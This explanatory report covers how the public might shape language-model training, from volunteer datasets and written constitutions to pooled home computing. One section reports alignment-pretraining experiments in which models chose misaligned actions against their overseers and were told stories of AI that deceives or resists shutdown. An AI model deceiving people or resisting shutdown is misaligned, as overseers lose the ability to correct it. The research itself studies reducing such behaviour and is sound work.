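# Training a language model with direct public participation: methods, prototypes and remaining obstacles

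## What it would mean for the public to shape a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Numbers inside the program, called weights, determine those probabilities, and training means adjusting the weights. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and the companies that build them make nearly all the decisions about training.

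A participatory language model is one whose training the public can shape directly. People might contribute text, computing power, written principles, ratings of answers or whole models of their own, and they would also have some authority over how the developer uses these contributions. Such contributions are already common, but contributors rarely have that authority. The stages at which they could exercise it depend on how training works.

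### From raw text to a released model

Most companies keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for one model family and how long each one took.

Pretraining comes first. The training software feeds the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and many opinions, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions.

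Mid-training applies the same next-token procedure to a smaller, more selective body of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the usual purpose is to strengthen particular skills, such as mathematics or coding, without losing general ability. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining amount, and took about a day and a half of computing. The team tried individual data sources in small runs, then compared candidate mixtures in central tests. A community with a good collection of writing in its own language would probably have more effect here than in pretraining, where that collection would be a tiny fraction of the text.

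Post-training teaches the base model to respond usefully. It often begins with fine-tuning on example conversations and continues with methods that reward better answers. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, post-training took about nine days, and everything before it took roughly 47. The full run would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per hour for each GPU, the type of processor that does most of the computation. That figure excludes the earlier research on smaller models.

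At release, the developer either offers the model only as an online service or publishes its weights. Anyone may download, run and further train an open-weight model, which gives outsiders power over their own copies. But their changes don't affect the version everyone else uses, and retraining takes equipment and skill that most people lack.

Training can continue after a model is released. After publishing Olmo 3, the team ran its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra training would cost roughly $225,000 at the same hourly price. Developers can also resume pretraining, an earlier stage of training. In Switzerland, a group led by two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus models in 2025. A year later, Xu, Turki and colleagues resumed pretraining from those weights (*Apertus 1.5*,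 2026), with 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one.

| Stage | What the public could supply | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text; computing power | The developer, who chooses sources, filters and languages |
| Mid-training | Small, carefully chosen collections of text | The developer, after trials of competing mixtures |
| Post-training | Example conversations, ratings, written principles | The developer, who writes the instructions for raters or the principles, and picks the training method |
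| Release | Tests of the finished model; whole models to combine with it | The developer, who sets the licence and decides whether to publish the weights |
| Later revision | Reports of faults, amended principles, new text, requests to remove text | The developer, who decides when to retrain and from which version |

### Ratings, reward models and written principles

Developers set a model's manners and values most deliberately during post-training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and human raters mark which they prefer. Training requires far more judgments than people could give, so engineers use the raters' choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by how much the raters would like them. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores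 them, and the training software adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The outcome therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer has told them to prefer. In a 2022 paper on training language models with RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that their model was fitted to a specific reference group and reflected the researchers' preferences as well as the raters', according to Peter and Devlin's *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025). Peter and Devlin also cite research in which paid raters tended to follow what they thought the client expected rather than their own views. Hiring a more varied group of raters may then change less than one would expect. A rater also cannot tell how a single choice affected the finished model, because the reward model combines it with thousands of others.

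Some newer methods involve people less. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and an AI judge can produce those pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The developers of Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 used both methods together. The public has little to rate in the answer to a mathematics problem, but choosing which tasks to reward still involves deciding what the model is for.

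In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, developers write a set of principles, called a constitution, and the model revises its own answers against excerpts from it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the revised answers and train it further with reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge applies the constitution in place of human raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes a model's values much easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of crowdworkers do. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that RLHF leaves values unstated inside preference data, whereas people can read, cite and dispute a constitution.

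Written principles also take little computing to apply. The small Apertus 1.5 model's training stage for one such document, the Apertus charter, used 8,354 prompts and took two hours on 128 GPUs. For a public body without a large computing budget, this is by far the most affordable way to start. The effect is shallow, however, because Xu and colleagues kept the stage short to avoid disturbing what the model had already learned.

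### Inclusion, consultation and authority

A blogger whose posts are in a pretraining dataset has contributed to the model, usually without knowing it. This is inclusion, which gives the blogger no say in the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction, noting that language models rely on text from vast numbers of people who cannot meaningfully take part in deciding what the system becomes. Inclusion continues in post-training. In one Olmo 3 mixture, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, about 302,000 of 2.1 million examples come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote.

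Some developers let people withdraw their text from training data. The Apertus team honours website owners' machine-readable requests to keep crawlers out, and applies them to copies of the site that crawlers had collected before the request. This gives owners no control over how the model is shaped. The team also removes the text before training, so a request cannot undo a text's influence on a model already trained on it. Version 1.5 was trained from the weights of version 1.0, so a site owner who objected between the two versions was too late to affect the training that version 1.5 inherited.

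In a consultation, the developer asks people what they think. For the first Apertus release, the team drafted a charter and then surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. *Apertus* (2025) reports high agreement with every principle and a plan to open the document to wider participation later. Respondents could approve or disapprove of the principles they were shown, and the team remained free to use or ignore their answers.

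Authority over a model is the power to make the final decision, and much of it lies in technical choices that are never put to a survey. Later in the same project, while preparing version 1.5, the engineers compared two ways of training the model to follow the charter: having it criticise its own answers, or having a separate model from the Chinese company Alibaba criticise them. Self-criticism produced answers closer to the charter, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% for the outside critic, but lowered the model's mathematics performance by roughly 3%, and the engineers chose the outside critic. They also released the large model without this stage because early trials had damaged its abilities, a problem they later traced to a mismatch in software settings. Both decisions seem reasonable as engineering, but they also determined how closely the models would follow the published charter,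 and the people who had answered the survey had no vote on either.

### Arnstein's ladder

City planners met the same confusion in the 1960s. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, and had watched officials use the word "participation" for very different arrangements. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorted these arrangements by how much power they gave residents. She criticised those that gave none, writing that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless."

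The ladder has eight rungs in three groups. The bottom group, nonparticipation, consists of manipulation and therapy. Despite its name, it refers to participation that officials stage to educate people or win their endorsement, so silently collecting someone's text is not on the ladder at all. A developer would be on these rungs if it finished training a model, invited a panel of citizens to a presentation about the model's values, and published their signatures as proof of public backing.

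Tokenism covers the next three rungs: informing, consultation and placation. People may receive information, give their views or even sit on an advisory board, but those in charge keep the right to decide. The Apertus survey is on the consultation rung, and Arnstein's complaint about surveys applies well to it. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers that they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else was available. Arnstein suggested that playgrounds might have ranked lower if the mothers had known that free health insurance was a possibility. Similarly, people who assess a finished list of principles may agree with every item even though the list leaves out the one they would have asked for.

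Arnstein grouped the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, as citizen power. Her fullest example of partnership is Philadelphia, where residents rejected a minor advisory role and rewrote that part of the city's application. Their organisation got five of eleven seats on the policy committee, and plans could go to the city council only after the organisation had reviewed them and settled any differences. It also received more than $20,000 a month and used part of the money to hire its own planners and technicians. The council kept a final veto under federal law.

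Beltoft and colleagues propose something close to partnership for AI constitutions. Any citizen could suggest or contest a provision, and a joint committee would vote on what enters the document. In their test version, the committee has 50 seats, half for developers and half for citizens chosen by lottery. So far it has run only as a computer simulation, with no real citizens and no trained model. In the Philadelphia case, residents had money to hire experts who answered to them. The simulation leaves this out, but the case suggests that citizens on an AI committee would need the same help to question a claim that some principle makes the model worse at mathematics.

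A higher rung is not always the better choice. Peter and Devlin cite earlier work on participatory design that avoids ranking its forms and rejects the view that ownership must be fully transferred. Arnstein herself took seriously the objection that community control could be costly and inefficient, or could leave people in charge of a programme without enough money to run it. Beltoft and colleagues make the more modest request that people state which rung their proposal occupies and why.

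### Six working tests

The following tests for a participatory language model are this report's own working standard for comparing projects. Nobody has formally adopted them.

1. Anyone affected by the model can take part. The people who suffer from a model's mistakes are often the best placed to recognise them.
2. The input binds the developer. Without an obligation, a developer can collect opinions and then train the model it had planned anyway.
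3. Contributors can trace the effect of their input on the model. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the developer kept its promise, and even Huang and colleagues, who trained a model on principles from the public, had no direct measure of how closely it followed them.
4. The public can revise the input later. Values and uses change, and any first version will contain mistakes.
5. A small group cannot capture the process. An organised faction, or one person with many accounts, could otherwise speak in the name of everyone.
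6. The model is good enough to use. Influence over a model that people ignore does nothing to change the ones they rely on.

Passing one test can make another harder to pass. Letting anyone join without checks makes capture easier, and a binding charter may reduce performance somewhat, as the Apertus engineers found on a small scale. Performance is already a problem for models built in the open. Before post-training, the large Apertus 1.5 model averaged 47.3% across six benchmarks of factual knowledge, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5, an open-weight model less than half its size, averaged 67.7%.

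Each kind of input has at least one working prototype, but no known system passes all six tests. Volunteers have written training conversations and lent their computers for pretraining, and members of the public have drafted principles and rated answers. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 61 whole models from academic researchers, who may withdraw them, although the organisers chose which models to use and how to combine them.

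## Text and conversations written by volunteers

People can shape a model's training text by writing it or by choosing which existing text to include. BigScience, an early large attempt, relied mostly on choosing existing text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, started this research workshop in 2021 and drew more than 1,000 volunteers, most of them researchers. France gave them computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. In July 2022 they released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

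About 62% of BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, came from sources that participants had proposed and documented, some of them at hackathons with regional groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. The rest of the 1.6 terabytes came from OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web pages. Software filtered out junk pages, and fluent speakers set the thresholds for their own languages because a rule that works for English can fail in another language. These volunteers had real influence over pretraining, which outsiders rarely have, but the people who had written the books, articles and web pages had no influence over it.

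The workshop ended in 2022. Anyone can still download BLOOM, but newer open-weight models soon overtook it, partly because it was trained on little text for its size (about 366 billion tokens, a fifteenth as many as the much smaller Olmo 3). Some participants moved on to BigCode, a similar project for computer code, which let programmers check whether its dataset contained their work and ask to have it removed.

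### From a volunteer's message to a training run

OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write the text themselves. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open AI datasets, ran the project as an open alternative to ChatGPT. The project's original published plan was to collect more than 50,000 human-written examples and train an assistant small enough for consumer hardware. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that by April 2023 more than 13,500 volunteers had produced 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including 8,576 synthetic messages.

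The messages formed conversation trees. Each tree began with a prompt, and any message could receive several competing replies. Volunteers played both the user and the assistant. Suppose one of them wrote, in French, an answer to another volunteer's question about pruning roses. The project changed its settings over time, but under those in force at publication the answer would have gone through these steps:

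1. The question needed a place. Three volunteers reviewed each new prompt, and because so many people liked writing prompts, a lottery decided which ones would grow into conversations. At publication, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees (78%) consisted of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery.
2. The answer needed approval. Three volunteers checked it for spam, rule-breaking and quality, and it had to reach an acceptance threshold of 0.6. The software deleted replies with more than four red flags, and moderators could delete any message. Every message below a deleted one also went, so a good answer could disappear because of a bad question.
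3. Three people ranked the answer against its rivals, and the software merged their rankings into one.
4. Engineers chose the training mixture. For one version of Falcon, an open-weight model with 40 billion weights, they took 29,899 examples from OpenAssistant and 58,508 from five other datasets, so volunteers supplied about a third. They used only 20 of the 35 languages, all of them European. French qualified, but nothing written in the other 15 languages could affect this model.
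5. The training software adjusted the weights to make the answer's tokens more probable. It used the question only as context. The person who asked about roses therefore influenced which subject the model practised, but not directly how it wrote.

The engineers trained a second Falcon model on only the top-ranked conversations, so an answer ranked second had no effect. On a set of OpenAI tests, the mixed version scored 0.44 and the top-ranked version 0.26, but language models acting as judges rated the top-ranked version higher. Much of the volunteers' influence thus depended on decisions the engineers made after the writing was finished.

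The organisers also set the standard for good writing. Their guidelines told volunteers to rank answers by accuracy, helpfulness and adherence to the rules, not by personal belief. An assistant asked for an opinion had to present at least two common viewpoints. Volunteers could rate the guidelines in a survey or propose changes, but those who followed them were mostly applying the organisers' judgment. This made the data more consistent and gave the volunteers less say over the model's values.

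The contributors were also a narrow group. In a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1% of respondents identified as male, and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers, and active members were probably the most likely to respond. The results are therefore a rough guide to the whole group, but they don't suggest that the project reached a cross-section of the public. Most messages were in English or Spanish. Spanish was common because well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community had publicised the project.

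A few "power users" wrote a significant share of the dataset, although Kilcher and colleagues give no percentage. The website awarded points, levels and places on daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards. These rewards helped get the work done but may also have increased the influence of people with a lot of spare time.

The resulting models were still far behind ChatGPT. On the same OpenAI tests, the ChatGPT model of the time scored 0.87 and the best OpenAssistant model scored 0.52. On a coding benchmark, they scored 0.72 and 0.20. The organisers declared the project complete later in 2023 and published a final, larger dataset. The project's conversations have stayed in use longer than its models, though they supplied only about one in 300 examples in the Olmo 3 mixture described earlier.

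### Aya and the languages of its volunteers

Aya recruited speakers of languages that OpenAssistant had mostly missed. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, organised nearly 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries. Fluent speakers wrote new prompts and answers, corrected existing ones and checked one another's work. In February 2024 the project released about 204,000 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages under a licence that permits almost any use.

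For many of these languages, it was the first sizeable set of instructions written by speakers rather than translated from English. The organisers also converted existing datasets into instructions and translated others by machine. The resulting collection had 513 million examples in 114 languages, of which volunteers had written about one in 2,500. The first Aya model, with 13 billion weights, handled 101 languages.

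Cohere has kept the Aya name for several later models. Its own researchers decide how to train them, and the volunteers have no formal vote. The volunteers' dataset remains available, so another group could use it to build a different model if it had the equipment to train one.

### Community data since 2025

In 2025, a group led by the non-profit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or under a licence that allows reuse. The group used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of similar size and training budget, which weakens the claim that a useful model needs text taken without permission. But an open licence gives only very general consent. Someone who released an article in 2012 for anyone to reuse had probably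 not imagined a chatbot, and the licence gives them no say in one trained on it.

Other projects let communities attach conditions to their data. Mozilla's Common Voice has collected 36,000 hours of speech in 300 languages from more than a million contributors, and anyone can use it for free for any purpose. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, the Mozilla Data Collective now serves communities that want different terms, including payment. SiliconANGLE traces the idea for the collective partly to Common Voice, where people were willing to contribute when they had a say in how the project was run. Common Voice collects speech, not text for language models, but the collective's terms could also cover a collection of stories or local records.

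For *Collective Narrative Grounding* (2026), Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker collected local knowledge in person at three workshops in Atlanta. The 24 participants told stories about places on a satellite image of their neighbourhood, which was projected onto a table. One described walking home from a festival in muddy boots along roads without proper pavements. Researchers transcribed the stories, extracted the factual claims and returned the results to the community for correction and consent.

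The planned system mainly uses these stories through retrieval. Software searches the collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the user's question, without changing the model's weights. Without the stories, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered four of 20 local questions fully correctly. Twelve answers were partly right or vague, three were wrong, and the published categories do not account for the remaining one. The missing facts often appeared in the stories, but Gao and colleagues had not yet tested whether supplying them would improve the answers. They also warn that such a collection may favour people with time or institutional backing, much as OpenAssistant did.

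### How small a volunteer corpus is

By a rough calculation, volunteers could write only a tiny share of a pretraining corpus. If OpenAssistant's messages averaged 200 tokens, the whole dataset held about 32 million tokens. The true figure is unlikely to be far higher, since the compressed file of every message in OpenAssistant's *oasst1* is only 53.6 megabytes. The dataset would make up roughly six in every million tokens if added to Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens.

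The same text would make up a larger share of the data in later stages of training. It would be about 0.03% of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training, or around 1% of a 4-billion-token fine-tuning run, the size used in one experiment with Olmo 3's conversation data. During fine-tuning, a few thousand good examples can change how a model responds, even though they add little to its knowledge.

Developers can increase a small collection's share of the training data by repeating it. This is partly a political choice, since it gives one community's text more influence relative to everyone else's. Repetition also has a technical limit, because a model trained on the same passages too many times starts to memorise them.

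### Stories about how an AI should behave

Under a 2026 proposal that is still a sketch, people would write stories about how an AI assistant ought to behave in situations they know well, moderators would filter the stories, and the developer would add them to the mid-training mixture. A nurse might describe an assistant that notices an error in a patient's notes and has to decide whom to tell. A story can include circumstances and doubts that a rating or a one-line principle leaves out, and mid-training can use it as written.

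It draws on experiments about what models learn from descriptions of AI. Most models are trained on text that includes science fiction and research papers about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model prompted to act as an AI assistant might imitate the AI in that text. To test this, *Alignment Pretraining* compared models with 6.9 billion weights whose training differed mainly in the text about AI. Each model received 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of mid-training. For two of the models, about 1% of the text came from documents written by other language models.

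The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it worked against the people responsible for the AI. The synthetic documents covered situations in one group of questions but not the other, so the researchers could test whether any effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
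|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Much of the benefit remained after post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. It also scored about four percentage points lower on average across seven general benchmarks.

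The timing of the documents also mattered. The researchers trained a finished base model on 1 billion more tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, and without any instruction about good behaviour, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time. The rate was 13.2% for a model that had seen eleven times as many synthetic tokens throughout its training. Adding the documents only during mid-training, as the community proposal suggests, was less effective, with a rate of 24.2%.

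One of the side experiments is more discouraging for communities. The team tried two collections of long fiction in mid-training, one with a virtuous character who followed a list of principles and another that added a loyal AI companion to classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*. Both did much worse than the short documents. The researchers suggest this is because most of the tokens in fiction describe plot and scenery, and because the short documents closely resembled the test scenarios. Community stories therefore seem more likely to work as short accounts of a single decision than as long tales.

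In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried a related method called model spec midtraining. Language models write documents that discuss a specification of how an assistant should behave, and the assistant model is trained on these before its usual post-training. This helped the model apply what it learned in post-training to new situations. Documents that explained the values behind the rules worked better than ones that only gave the rules. Organisers of a writing project could use this finding by asking contributors to explain why the assistant in their story acts as it does.

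These experiments used text written by language models, or ordinary web text with some documents filtered out, rather than stories gathered from the public. Human writing might be more varied and convincing than model-written text, or it might be too inconsistent to have much effect. Nobody has yet compared them.

### Mixed results on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same synthetic documents in March 2026 on a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial model from 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

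On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before and mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversation, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same on most tests, and both matched or beat the model trained on neither. The model trained on bad examples did best on one test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision, their average scores did not differ significantly.

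OpenAI suggests that reading about either kind of AI may make the subject more prominent for the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily in later training. If so, a volunteer's story about an honest assistant may help, but not in the way the volunteer intended, and a story about a dishonest one might help just as much. This would make it very hard to show contributors what their stories had changed.

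The results don't rule out the proposal. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas model spec midtraining showed benefits when safety training followed it. OpenAI also tested only one collection of documents, and its 340 million tokens may have been too few. But even that amount would be a lot for volunteers to write. The documents averaged roughly 1,500 tokens, or a little over 1,000 words, so OpenAssistant's 13,500 contributors would each have had to write 17 documents.

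Developers could also use existing text to teach a model civic ideas. In *The Civic LLM Working Paper*, Ceresa and Ceresa argue that web text tends to reduce democracy to choices and procedures. They propose a written scheme of civic roles, institutions, practices and values, which developers would use to select and weight training text. They expect only small changes in how a model describes public life and have not tested the idea. If anyone does, who writes the scheme will matter as much as which text is chosen, because a few researchers could decide the weighting without consulting anyone else.

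### Opt-outs and withdrawing text after training

Opt-outs work best when they are made before training. European Union copyright law lets rights holders reserve their work from commercial text mining, often through machine-readable requests like those the Apertus team honours. These requests usually cover a whole website, but people who post on a forum rarely control the site, and copies of their posts may exist elsewhere. BigCode let individuals request the removal of their own work, but removals did not affect models that had already been trained.

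A text can't be deleted separately from a trained model, because each passage slightly shifts billions of weights and every later passage shifts the same weights again. To remove a text's influence with certainty, a developer must go back to weights saved before the text was added and repeat all the training since. For Olmo 3, this would take up to nine days if the text entered in post-training, about ten and a half days if it entered in mid-training, and up to 56 days if it was there from the start. A developer could do less retraining by collecting removal requests and applying them together at the next planned retraining. Other methods need less computation and adjust the finished weights so that the model stops producing the unwanted material, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed the text's influence.

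An open dataset makes withdrawal harder still. OpenAssistant excluded deleted messages from its exports, but once it published the data under an open licence, anyone could copy it and train on it. A volunteer who changed their mind would have to contact every developer who had copied the data or trained on it. OpenAssistant told volunteers that they were contributing to a public dataset, though few could have known which models would use it.

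Some newer designs keep contributions outside the main weights, either as whole model components that contributors can withdraw or as text for retrieval. The Atlanta project stores stories as text, and its community reviewers can remove one at any time. The system can then no longer retrieve that story, and the model does not need retraining. However, a story stored this way affects only the answers for which the system retrieves it, not the model's general behavior.

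## Computing power supplied by volunteers

Volunteers can also lend the computers used for training. Most developers pretrain on chips in a single data centre, and BigScience used a public supercomputer for BLOOM. A few projects have instead pooled computers in different places over the internet. Two models trained this way, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, were reported in 2026 and used machines lent by strangers.

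Volunteers who lend computing power get a say in the model only if the organisers give them one, because a chip does the same arithmetic whoever owns it. People who write training conversations, by contrast, put some of their own judgment into the model.

### Why pretraining needs fast links

Engineers speed up pretraining by running copies of the model on many chips. Each chip processes different text and computes a gradient, a set of numbers that indicates how each weight should change. The chips average their gradients, apply the same update so that the copies stay identical, and repeat the process. For a model with billions of weights, each exchange of gradients moves tens of gigabytes.

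Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues estimate in *AGORA* (2026) that one exchange would take tens of minutes over a home connection, while a whole training step in a data centre takes less than a second. Their model, Pluralis-8B, needed 60,000 steps. With one 20-minute exchange per step, averaging alone would have taken more than two years.

Engineers also have to split large models across several chips, because the weights don't fit in one chip's memory. The chips then send each other intermediate results for every passage. In Pluralis-8B, the uncompressed results for one passage of 4,096 tokens would total 671 megabits at each boundary between machines and take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection.

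Ordinary training software also requires every chip to stay connected. If one drops out, the others stall, and engineers restart the run from saved weights. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on a cluster run by a single operator, and home computers drop out far more often.

Older volunteer projects avoided these problems because their tasks were independent. SETI@home, launched in 1999, sent each home computer its own piece of radio-telescope data, so no computer had to wait for another. In 2021, Diskin and colleagues showed that approved volunteers could train a small language model together over the internet. Two methods from 2023 helped make larger runs possible. In DiLoCo, machines train separate copies of the model and rarely exchange updates. In SWARM parallelism, machines divide one model among themselves and route work around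 those that fail.

### Training a copy and exchanging updates occasionally

Covenant-72B follows the DiLoCo approach. Each participant, or peer, needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chips, enough to train a complete copy of the 72-billion-weight model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe rounds that work as follows:

1. Every peer starts with the same weights, θ, and trains its own copy for 20 minutes. It takes 30 steps on text assigned to it and ends with slightly different weights, θᵣ.
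2. The peer calculates its update, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. One update now stands in for 30 separate gradients.
3. The peer compresses the update. It divides most of the numbers into blocks of 4,096, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds each of these to two bits. Recording a number's position takes another 12 bits, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, a saving of about 146 times. The peer adds most of what it left out to its next update, so small changes that keep recurring eventually get through.
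4. Peers upload their updates to online storage. A program called a validator selects up to 20, and every peer downloads the same selection and applies the average: new θ = θ − α × average update. The organisers kept α at 1 for most of the run and reduced it to 0.65 when progress slowed near the end.

The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model one seventh the size, each exchange took about 8.3 minutes after 38 minutes of training.

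The connection speeds published for Covenant-72B are hard to reconcile with that 70-second figure. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is still about two gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take around ten minutes. Seventy seconds would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, but few homes have a connection eight times as fast.

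### Holding one slice of the model

Agora, built by the company Pluralis Research, gives each machine only part of the model. Pluralis tested it on Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion weights, between 14 May and 23 June 2026. The company divided the model's 32 layers into seven consecutive slices and put copies of each slice on several machines. A passage of training text went through them like this:

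1. A program called a trainer, which has the text but none of the weights, sent the passage to a machine holding the first slice.
2. That machine returned its intermediate results, and the trainer passed them to a machine holding the second slice, and so on to the seventh.
3. The last machine compared the model's predictions with the actual next tokens. The trainer then went back along the same route, and each machine worked out how its own weights should change.
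4. Once the machines holding a slice had together processed 2,048 passages, each of them adjusted its weights.
5. Every 20 steps, the machines with the same slice averaged 5% of their weights in the background, a different 5% each time. A full cycle took 400 steps.

The design also cut the traffic between slices by a factor of 100. Pluralis restricted the layers so that a machine could send its result for each token as about 51 numbers instead of 5,120. The receiving machine can rebuild the full result exactly, but the restriction is a permanent part of the model.

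Agora processed about 170,000 tokens per second, 63% of what a cluster of data-centre chips with the same theoretical computing power achieved with a similar model. Extra bandwidth above the minimum connection speed made no difference, but delay did. Contributors with the longest delays completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower cards.

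Splitting the model makes it much easier to take part. A Covenant-72B peer had to store and train the whole model, whereas an Agora contributor needed one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which the best gaming cards have. But Agora's machines had to communicate constantly, while Covenant's could work alone for 20 minutes.

### Departures and false work

Covenant-72B kept spare peers to cope with departures. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates and the validator used those from 16.9, so another peer could quickly replace one that left. Agora's machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each machine kept nothing about a passage between requests, so a trainer could send the next request to any other machine with the same slice. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the model's predictions got worse but recovered within a few thousand steps.

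The weights that a new machine downloaded when joining Agora were out of date by the time they arrived. So for 400 steps the machine only received averaged weights, and for another 100 it processed text without affecting the average. At roughly 50 seconds per step, this took about seven hours. A machine that failed two out of three averaging rounds shut itself down. Pluralis chose this rule after tests on a smaller model, in which learning slowed markedly once fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each round.

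Open runs also need to detect people who submit nothing useful, especially if they expect payment. Covenant's validator applies a sample of updates to the model and measures whether each one improves the model's predictions on a small amount of text. It also compares the improvement on the text a peer was assigned with the improvement on randomly chosen text. An update that helps more on the random text gets a negative score, because the peer probably copied someone else's work or ignored its assignment. The system also scales down unusually large updates so that no peer can dominate the average.

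Agora does most of its checking before a machine joins. A central service called the Authorizer tests the hardware and connection, confirms that the software is unmodified, and issues a credential that it can later refuse to renew. Only machines run by Pluralis performed the averaging. Avraham and colleagues don't describe any routine recalculation of contributors' results, so a machine that passed the entry check could probably return false results for a while. Both systems call themselves permissionless, meaning that people can join without an organiser's prior approval, but each has a gatekeeper that can exclude a machine or ignore its work.

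### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on Covenant-72B, two earlier models trained over the internet (INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience) and several models trained in ordinary data centres. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 sites with 112 data-centre chips in total. Psyche Consilience was still in progress, and they tested a version from its first run. The table gives each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its estimated training computation, calculated as 6 × weights × training tokens. The factor of 6 is used because each weight takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction.

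| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Who could contribute computers | Approximate operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the required hardware | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
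| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone with the required hardware, up to 60 machines at once | 2.6 × 10²² | Not reported |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Nobody outside the project | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Nobody outside Meta | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

On this test, Covenant-72B matched K2 and Llama 2, two models of similar size trained in data centres. It scored lower than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6%, against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for Llama 2). After fine-tuning, it followed instructions better than either model's chat version. On school-level mathematics problems it scored 63.9%, between Llama 2's 52.2% and K2's 79.0%.

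Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in their data, training recipes and amount of text. They suspect these differences explain the gaps better than the internet connection does. For the same reason, Covenant's lead over INTELLECT-1 and Consilience is weak evidence of whether open or approved participation works better. Consilience's score is close to that of random guessing.

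Llama 2, released in 2023, is also an old model to compare against. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it seemed a little old-fashioned by 2026.

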